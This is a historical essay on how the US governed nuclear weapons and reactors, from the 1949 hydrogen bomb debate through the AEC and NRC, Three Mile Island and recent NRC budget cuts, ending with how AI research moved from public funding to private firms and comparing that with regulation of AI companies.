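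The five commissioners split. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and develop the weapon if that failed. Strauss was soon urging Truman to proceed at the highest priority. The commissioners acknowledged in their memorandum to Truman, reprinted in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question themselves.

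McMahon was already trying to settle whether to build the hydrogen bomb. In November he visited Los Alamos, where the physicist Edward Teller put the chance of success at better than even. He then sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words, largely answering the General Advisory Committee. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and he thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) also had its own staff, under executive director William Borden, study the hydrogen bomb and international control.

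Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for advice. Paul Fine, of the AEC's staff, estimated that making enough tritium just for tests by 1952 might require new reactors costing $150 million. He calculated that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would devastate hardly more area than the fission bombs that the same plants and materials could produce. He also asked whether there were enough targets for weapons that large. Smyth and a colleague complained, according to Hewlett and Duncan, that the military could see all of the AEC's technical information but told the AEC almost nothing about how useful the weapon would be in war.

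The General Advisory Committee gradually lost its part in the argument. On 20 January 1950 the JCAE held its main hearing on the policy, and the only witnesses were General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Robert LeBaron, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee. The JCAE's members had read the General Advisory Committee's report but did not call its authors. Lilienthal wanted to show Oppenheimer the Joint Chiefs' written reply to the report, but on 23 January he learned that Truman regarded the reply as confidential advice. On 31 January Truman met his three advisers for a few minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and told the AEC to continue work on it.

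The dissenters of 1949 fared better than Szilard had in 1945, when Groves held back his petition until it was too late. The law gave them a place inside the government, they saw the secret data, and their written reasons reached the president in time. He still chose the other side, as he was entitled to, because the central question was how to deal with the Soviet Union, and no physicist could settle that for him. Because the government had several sets of experts, McMahon could also find a distinguished expert who agreed with him.

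Hewlett and Duncan think the opponents lost the protection that technical advisers normally enjoy because they argued on moral grounds. That seems partly fair, but the advisers could hardly have based their case on physics, since their honest technical estimate was that the bomb could probably be built. Their doubts about the design were also sound. Its prospects declined during 1950, and the device that the AEC successfully tested in November 1952 depended on new ideas from 1951.

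Herbert York, the first director of the government's second weapons laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct and that the country could safely have waited. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or weakness. Both may be right, since York's case depends mainly on how quickly the United States could have caught up.

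### Secrecy and the Oppenheimer hearing

The public heard little of this before Truman decided. The General Advisory Committee had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement, and McMahon had urged Truman to take the question to the people. After Senator Johnson mentioned the weapon on television, Truman instead called in McMahon and the attorney general to stop leaks. The *New York Times* reported the dispute on its front page only two weeks before the decision, and the advisers' report remained secret until 1974.

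In March 1950 the AEC ordered everyone in the programme to say nothing technical about hydrogen bombs. The order covered even unclassified information published before the project began, according to a news report of the time, *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb*. The report also mentions that the magazine *New Republic* had estimated the stockpile at 200 to 300 bombs. Figures the government released decades later show 170 at the end of 1949 and 299 a year later, so the estimate was close. But the magazine's readers could not know that at the time, and Congress and the press could not confidently rely on the estimate.

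Even the AEC's official historians had to leave things out. Hewlett and Duncan had full access to its records and wrote in 1972 that the agency had not tried to change their interpretations. But they could not print the numbers behind the arguments over weapons production, and they had to invent a name for the successful hydrogen bomb design because the real one was classified.

Secrecy also made expert advisers vulnerable, since they could work only as long as the government let them see secret material. In November 1953 Borden, who had left the JCAE, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and held a hearing in the spring of 1954. Much of the case concerned his prewar Communist associates and a false story he had told security officers, but the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen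 bomb. In the transcript excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the AEC's lawyer quoted the advice Oppenheimer had signed in 1949 and made him concede that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

A three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed four to one, with Smyth dissenting, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The majority said they relied on defects in his character and associations, not on his views about the bomb. Scientists could still see that he had to defend at a security hearing advice the government had asked him for. The case gave other experts a reason to be careful, though nobody can count the objections they later kept to themselves. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

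### Inspectors who also build

Early in 1946, while Congress was still debating the McMahon bill, the State Department was looking for a way to control atomic energy internationally. Most people who thought about the problem began with inspection. Time reported that Groves told McMahon's committee that inspectors must be able to go everywhere, even "into every man's house". Acheson, then under secretary of state, led a committee that appointed a board of five consultants under Lilienthal. They included Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

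The board also began with inspection, but within weeks gave up on it as the main safeguard. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that reactors for electricity and reactors for bombs are much the same until late in the process, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. The technology was also changing quickly. Inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an agency that did no research would always learn about new methods late.

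They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, because checking accounts and hunting for signs of bad faith was an "immense and dreary task", and the people able to do it well would have more interesting offers. Even a single gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch individual employees as well as instruments.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. The Authority would also do research, even on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if some other material became dangerous. Countries and companies could operate safer reactors under licence, and the Authority's researchers would inspect these reactors while visiting to help with the work. Since nobody else could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, any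 secret mine or enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what it was for.

The plan had its own weaknesses. The board relied on "denatured" plutonium, which it believed countries could use in reactors but not easily in bombs. Plutonium turned out to be much harder to make unsuitable for weapons than the board had hoped. An agency that builds reactors may also become reluctant to find fault with them. The AEC later faced this conflict when it both promoted and regulated private reactors.

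Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted countries to outlaw and destroy atomic weapons first, while the United States intended to keep its bombs until the system was working. By the end of the year the negotiations had effectively failed.

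In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects how they use it, but countries keep their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors. Barnard and colleagues had said that a similar arrangement would fail.

The worst failure came in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at the same site. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council let them go wherever they wanted. Iraq's main method was magnetic separation, which Tennessee Eastman had used at Oak Ridge in the 1940s and the United States had since described publicly. The right to enter undeclared buildings, and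 better intelligence about which ones to enter, would have helped the inspectors more than inventiveness.

IAEA inspectors did better when they had good samples. In 1992 the agency's scientists analysed material from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and the agency could only refer the matter to the Security Council. In early 2003 its inspectors correctly reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American government wrongly believed that Iraq had, and did not follow the advice of specialists from its own weapons laboratories, who doubted a central piece of its evidence, a shipment of aluminium tubes.

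Barnard and colleagues were right that inspectors need to understand the technology about as well as the people they inspect, but the IAEA has achieved this without running the industry. It recruits many inspectors from national nuclear programmes and sends samples to its own laboratories and to government laboratories in several countries. An international agency could not have done this in 1946, when most of the people who knew how to build nuclear plants worked for the United States government or its contractors.

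## From 1954: regulating privately owned reactors

Until 1954 the law kept American companies from owning power reactors or their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them build and own reactors under licence. Officials then had to judge machines that private firms had designed and paid for. This is closer to the problem governments have with AI companies than anything in the Manhattan Project.

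### The 1954 Act

The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the regulator's official history, traces the 1954 Atomic Energy Act mainly to the Cold War (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Britain and the Soviet Union were making progress with civilian reactors, and Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned that countries short of electricity would align with the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race".

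The Act gave the AEC two duties besides making weapons: encouraging private firms to use atomic energy and protecting the public from its hazards. A company that wanted to build a reactor first sent the AEC a safety analysis. If this gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk, the company received a construction permit. After construction, the AEC checked the plant against its safety requirements and, if satisfied, issued a second licence to load fuel and start up.

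An applicant could start building without a final design. The AEC's staff had too little operating experience to write general standards, so they judged each proposal separately and put off unanswered questions until the second stage. By then the owner had spent most of the money, so a refusal would have been very expensive.

The first application under the AEC's programme of support for private reactors showed how its two duties could conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fissile material than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC refused to show the report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the JCAE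 only in confidence. While staff were still reviewing the application, Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told congressmen that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

The JCAE's chairman, Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate reactors. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that enough qualified people would take purely regulatory jobs. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues had predicted the same difficulty for international inspectors. The JCAE was also pressing the AEC to get reactors built quickly, and some committee members wanted the government to build six itself. AEC Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed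 aborning by unnecessary regulation".

Anderson settled for more openness. Congress made the advisory committee's reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

### Insurance and fuel

DuPont had asked the government to cover its losses before building Hanford, and the reactor companies wanted similar protection. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage for each reactor. That was far more than any other American industry could get, but General Electric told the JCAE that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided additional coverage.

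The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to private insurance and capped liability for a single accident at the combined total of $560 million, though Congress could vote to provide more. Walker and Wellock describe the $500 million as a rather arbitrary figure. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident might cause.

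The JCAE had asked for an estimate while it considered the bill. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a sudden loss of cooling water, combined with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* notes that the AEC, after polling experts, considered such an accident extremely unlikely. If it had happened, the insurance would have paid for about 8 per cent of the damage. The Act guaranteed victims some compensation, but it also removed much of the financial risk that might have made the companies more careful.

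The government still owned the fuel and lent it to reactor operators. In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own it, and the lending ended in the early 1970s. The AEC kept the enrichment plants, so a utility that owned uranium still had to pay the government to enrich it. The government now depended on licences and inspection to oversee the reactors themselves.

### The reactor boom

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to start a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs would produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had run a reactor much larger than 200 megawatts.

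Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The staff had good reason to be slow, because larger reactors raised a safety question that small ones had not.

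### The emergency core cooling hearings

Most American power reactors are cooled by water. After shutdown, the fuel still gives off up to 7 per cent of its earlier heat output, which is enough to melt the core if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes. An emergency core cooling system uses pumps, tanks and pipes to flood the core with replacement water before it melts.

For years the AEC treated the containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, as the last defense if the core melted. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that molten fuel from one of the new, larger reactors might get through the containment. Public safety then depended heavily on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a full-sized reactor.

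The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, was more interested in the fast breeder, and the agency moved money from safety research to pay for it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site, explains that Shaw trusted good engineering standards and backup systems to prevent a meltdown and saw little use in studying one moment by moment. The regulatory staff needed the results but had no research budget. Shaw forbade the researchers to discuss their emergency cooling experiments with the regulatory staff, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004).

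Some of the other evidence came from the manufacturers. *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018) criticizes the AEC for paying Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems in the late 1960s.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments. They electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. A real core was 144 inches long and its pipes were arranged differently, so the result did not prove that a real reactor's emergency cooling system would fail. But nobody had predicted it, and the companies and the AEC relied on predictions of the same kind to show that reactors were safe.

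The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and for a time withheld them even from the JCAE, which the law required it to keep fully informed. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it published interim rules for emergency cooling. These limited the temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit during an accident. News of the results leaked anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, concluded that the emergency cooling systems were likely to fail.

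The AEC hoped that a single public hearing would settle the matter for all reactors, so that critics could not raise it again at every plant. The hearing opened on 27 January 1972 before a three-member board of AEC employees, according to *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* by Ford and Kendall (1974), who both belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The other participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had first raised the alarm about meltdowns, stayed away. Its chairman wrote in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (Siess, 1972) that the committee wanted to give advice only in written consensus reports.

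Daniel Ford questioned witnesses for the citizens' groups. He had no training in nuclear technology, and the industry's lawyers spent most of a day trying to stop him. But he had studied the subject well enough to question Shaw for hours. When Ford asked which experiments supported a particular method of calculating heat transfer, for example, Shaw could not remember.

The more serious criticism came from the government's own experts. Several researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, along with some of the AEC's regulatory staff, doubted that the interim rules provided enough protection. Tests at Oak Ridge suggested that hot cladding might swell and block the cooling water, or become brittle and shatter. The experts also distrusted the computer programs that predicted how an accident would develop. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, wrote to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that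 he had a "basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations" when no full-scale experiment had checked them.

Most of these experts said that nobody knew how large the safety margin was, not that the systems would fail. Under questioning by industry lawyers, some admitted that mistakes in their calculations had made the rules look worse than they were. The AEC's managers had mistaken a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety, which was easier to do because the AEC also wanted the reactors built.

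Schlesinger asked his staff which of their assumptions were cautious. They listed more than twenty, but admitted that a few others were not, including those about fuel swelling and core collapse. In April 1973 they proposed lowering the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, requiring designs that would keep the core coolable even if the fuel swelled, and setting stricter requirements for computer calculations. They expected that some plants would have to cut their power by up to 20 per cent.

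The hearing ended in July 1973 after 125 days of sessions and 22,380 pages of transcript. That December, the commissioners adopted the staff's proposals almost unchanged. Henry Kendall called them cosmetic and wanted power cuts of at least 50 per cent, while the industry complained that the costs might be prohibitive. The hearing had already led Westinghouse to redesign its fuel to run cooler in an accident, and one of the company's officials privately told Ford that the proceedings were having a good effect.

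While the AEC was still considering the rules, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and others had asked it to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975. In the opinion, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter as *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the judges accepted that the law required reasonable assurance of safety, not a guarantee. They added that an agency could hardly hold a hearing on stricter rules if it had to close plants whenever a witness criticised them. That is a fair point, but the ruling also meant that reactors could keep running while experts disagreed about a central safety system.

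The Idaho test reactor finally simulated a large pipe break with nuclear fuel in December 1978. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an unsigned technical history, reports that the reactor's experiments showed how cautious the 1973 rules were. The AEC had therefore probably been right about the equipment, but it had licensed dozens of reactors before it had the test results to support its judgment.

### The AEC splits

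Schlesinger had told the industry in October 1971 that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He enlarged the regulatory staff, but the hearings revealed that many of the agency's own experts disagreed with its management. By 1973 even the industry wanted a separate regulator, partly because it hoped the public would trust that regulator's decisions and partly because it expected to get licences faster.

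President Nixon proposed the split in June 1973 as part of a reorganisation of energy policy. The Senate wanted the government to help citizens' groups pay for lawyers and experts in licensing cases. Chet Holifield, a former JCAE chairman who steered the bill through the House, had the provision removed. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. Another new agency took over the AEC's research and weapons work.

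The NRC kept most of the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unsolved problems. Daniel Ford had warned the Senate that the same people would be doing the same job. Colleagues who were building reactors could no longer overrule the regulators, but the regulators still thought about safety mainly as a question of equipment. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled the emergency cooling of one reactor, though other pumps kept the core cool. The NRC tightened its rules on fire protection but gave less attention to how plants trained their workers.

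### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The emergency cooling system came on as designed. But the instruments led the operators to think that the reactor had too much water, and they reduced the flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

The containment building at Three Mile Island held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped, and Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But officials knew very little during the emergency. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told his colleagues that he and Pennsylvania's governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". His staff feared for two days that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor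 might explode, then found there was too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area.

A very similar malfunction had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where an operator stopped the leak in time. The NRC knew about it and had also received a draft report by Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, that explained how the water level could mislead operators in this way. Neither the NRC nor the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, warned other plants. Unlike the FAA in the case of the 737 MAX, the NRC had the essential information in its files, but nobody there was assigned to look for patterns in reports from working plants.

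President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. It took more than 150 depositions and reported in October 1979. It found that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident if people had not made mistakes, and it blamed both the companies and the NRC for the operators' poor training.

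The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC still had some of the AEC's promotional outlook and sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. It criticised the agency for relying too much on companies' own information when inspecting them, leaving general safety problems unresolved, and neglecting emergency planning. The commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, was "unable to fulfill its responsibility for providing an acceptable level of safety".

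This is strong evidence that separating regulation from promotion had not been enough. It is weaker evidence of regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because most of the failures the commission described came from inattention and poor management, and the commission did not show that companies had caused them by lobbying.

The White House accepted 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. It rejected the proposal to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator, but gave the chairman more power in emergencies. The NRC created an office to study reports from working plants, demanded better training and control rooms, and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each reactor. It fined the plant's operator a record $155,000. The fine would have been $725,000 without the legal limit.

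### Resident inspectors and INPO

The NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at some plants shortly before the accident. Afterwards it assigned at least two resident inspectors to every site. They work for the government but have offices at the plant, and can walk into the control room, watch maintenance and read the operators' logs without arranging a visit. The NRC therefore depends less on what the company chooses to report. The country now has roughly 95 power reactors at about 55 sites, so two inspectors per site would be about 110 people, a small part of the NRC's staff.

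The utilities also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Its teams include experienced engineers and operators on loan from other companies. They visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a study based on well over a hundred interviews, calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success and INPO a powerful force for change.

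The book's title suggests the main reason. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them, so the well-run companies had a strong interest in improving the worst ones. They were also freer to share what they knew, since most utilities had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

INPO gave its grades to chief executives at private meetings, in front of their peers. Peers who ran reactors were harder to dismiss as ignorant of the business than a government inspector was. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer took them into account.

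Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. The threat of a government shutdown seems to have made the industry's own criticism much harder to ignore. INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages candour but leaves the public unable to judge them.

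### Did the NRC stifle nuclear power?

Critics of the NRC argue that it made reactors safer in theory but too expensive to build. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. Many of the plants then under construction had to change their designs as rules changed, and each year of delay added another year of interest on the loans. In early 1979 the NRC had 133 general safety tasks open, any of which might lead to new requirements.

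More recent applicants have complained about the cost of the paperwork. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first design for NRC approval. Only a large company or one with patient investors can spend that much before it sells anything.

The best-known plant blocked by the rules was Shoreham, on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans but could not make state governments help write them. New York refused, saying Long Island's residents could not evacuate in time. The owner finished the plant at a cost of over $5 billion but never ran it commercially.

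Defenders reply first that applications to build reactors had already fallen sharply before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had been doubling about every ten years, but its growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities found they had ordered more plants than they needed. Inflation and high interest rates made any large project harder to finance. The low prices of the 1960s were also a misleading baseline, because General Electric and Westinghouse had sold those early plants at a loss.

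The NRC paused licensing after the accident but resumed in August 1980, when it granted a full-power licence. It granted more than 40 others over the next nine years. In 2012 it licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original price. Incomplete designs, faulty construction work and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse caused much of the delay and extra cost. NuScale also got its approval, but its first group of customers cancelled their project in 2023 as the expected price of the electricity rose.

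Regulation probably added a great deal to the cost of plants under construction in the 1970s. Part of that cost came from the 1950s decision, which the industry had wanted, to let companies build first and answer safety questions later. But changing rules cannot explain why utilities needed fewer plants, or why Vogtle's builders had such trouble with a design the NRC had already approved. Nobody can reliably quantify the accidents the rules prevented, so the cost alone doesn't show that the rules were too strict.

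### The NRC since 2025

The critics have recently had more influence on policy. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to work more efficiently and to revise its mission statement, which now includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. This moves the NRC some way toward promoting the industry, as the AEC was required to do, but does not make promotion one of its duties.

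In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The order also required it to reorganise with fewer staff and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. The next month he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, which made the others' independence less certain.

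In April 2026 the NRC requested $892.3 million and the equivalent of 2,606 full-time staff for the 2027 financial year. That is about 8 per cent less money and 196 fewer staff than in 2026, according to FedScoop, a trade publication. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told lawmakers that the country urgently needed more electricity for AI data centres and industry, and that the question was whether it could build quickly and at lower cost. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear predicts in its *Expert Hill briefing on nuclear power unaffordability and risks* (2026) that removing safety and environmental laws will deliver little new power and cost taxpayers and customers billions.

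The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of its work, which some people want to copy for AI. In its June 2025 budget request, the NRC planned to recover $819.4 million of its $971.5 million budget for 2026 from fees, or about 84 per cent. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) divides a nearly identical total into $189.4 million for services such as reviewing applications and $630.3 million in annual charges. Congress sets the budget, so a company cannot punish the NRC for an unwelcome decision by refusing to pay. But the fees give companies a reason to want a smaller regulator. The NRC has proposed fixed caps on service fees in *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*.

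The reactor safety programme would get $460.7 million in 2027, a cut of 8.3 per cent. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* quotes the NRC as attributing the cut to faster licensing and oversight, but also to less research on reactors. The NRC expects to review new kinds of reactor with that smaller research budget. The AEC's regulators learned in 1971 how hard it is to judge a new design when someone else controls the experiments.

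## 1956 to 2022: AI development moves from public funding to private firms

Governments paid for much of the early research on artificial intelligence, but none controlled the field as the US Atomic Energy Commission controlled atomic energy. After 2012 the most advanced work became far more expensive, and companies paid for it. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, officials had little more information about it than the company's customers did.

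### Public money without a public monopoly

The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, supported by $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. The military soon became a more important funder. The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, an early neural network, and from the early 1960s the main American sponsor was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA). In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included AI. It also supported groups at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

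The agency's managers picked researchers they trusted and largely let them choose their own problems. Under this arrangement, unlike Groves's contracts with DuPont, the universities owned their laboratories and the researchers published their results. Officials still learned a lot, because they read the proposals and progress reports and some had been researchers themselves.

Public funding for AI rose and fell with the field's results. In 1966 an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translators and cost about twice as much, and agencies stopped paying for most of it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a dismissive review of AI, and many British universities lost their funding for it.

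Governments returned to funding AI in the 1980s. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort costing more than 50 billion yen to build computers that could reason. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, for which the state put up £200 million and companies £150 million. DARPA spent about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing programme. The Japanese project produced working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary commercial computers had improved so quickly.

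Some of the more successful public projects ended up in private hands. In 2005 DARPA offered $2 million for a driverless car that could cross 132 miles of desert. A Stanford team won, and its leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's driverless car project. Apple's assistant Siri grew out of another DARPA programme.

### Why no Atomic Energy Act followed

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Legislators had no comparable reason to act on AI, which disappointed its funders for most of its history. They would not have taken seriously a proposal for a state monopoly on early AI programs, such as those that played draughts.

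A government monopoly on AI would also have been hard to enforce. The 1946 Act worked partly because fissile material came from a few enormous plants. AI researchers used general-purpose computers that manufacturers also sold to banks and airlines, and anyone could copy a program. Congress had also moved in the opposite direction from the 1946 Act on patents, passing the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities and small firms own inventions they made with federal money.

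The government did try to control research in encryption, a neighbouring field. In 1978, at the urging of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. The NSA had a direct interest in encryption and employed mathematicians who could judge it. No agency had the same stake in AI, so it is hard to say who in Washington would have asked for the power to control AI research.

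### Computing, data and salaries

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. They had trained it in about a week on two video-game graphics cards, which any university could have afforded. Google bought the researchers' small company the next year. In 2020 OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on a cluster of machines that Microsoft provided, using several hundred thousand times as much computation as AlexNet had required.

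Companies kept adding computing power because researchers had found that a language model's errors fell in a fairly regular way as its size, training data and training computing power increased. A firm could therefore estimate how much more accurate a larger model would be before paying to train it, but not which new abilities it would have.

Universities could not keep up with the demand for computing power. At Canada's public computing service for researchers, demand for graphics processors, the chips most used in AI, grew 25-fold from 2013, and the service could meet only a fifth of it. Academic groups also rarely employ the engineers needed to deal with failing hardware during large training runs. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) describes the costs as prohibitive for academic laboratories working alone. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that hoped to work free of financial pressure.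 In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise money for computing and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Companies also had data that universities could not collect. In 2020, people sent roughly 100 billion messages a day on Facebook's WhatsApp. This advantage probably mattered less for language models than for products such as targeted advertising, since most of GPT-3's training text came from public web pages.

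Salaries drew people away from public research. In 2015, Uber hired about 40 people from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon. OpenAI's tax filings, which it had to publish as a non-profit, show that it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Congress had exempted the AEC from civil service pay rules, but AI had no equivalent agency.

### Industry's share of the field

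In a 2023 *Science* article, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift. They combined data on conference papers, model sizes and results on 20 standard tests with records of where PhD graduates went to work.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
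| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the ten largest models, averaged over three years | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, had the best test result | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The change is clearest in the figures for graduates and large models. The test results changed less because companies were already involved in most of the best ones before 2017. Ahmed and his colleagues used the number of weights in a model as a rough guide to its computing power and ability. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, since a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developers train it for longer.

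They also compare the more than $340 billion that industry worldwide spent on AI in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that American agencies outside defence allocated to it. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares companies worldwide with one country's civilian agencies, but the gap was certainly large. In 2019, Google's parent company had also spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind, one of its subsidiaries.

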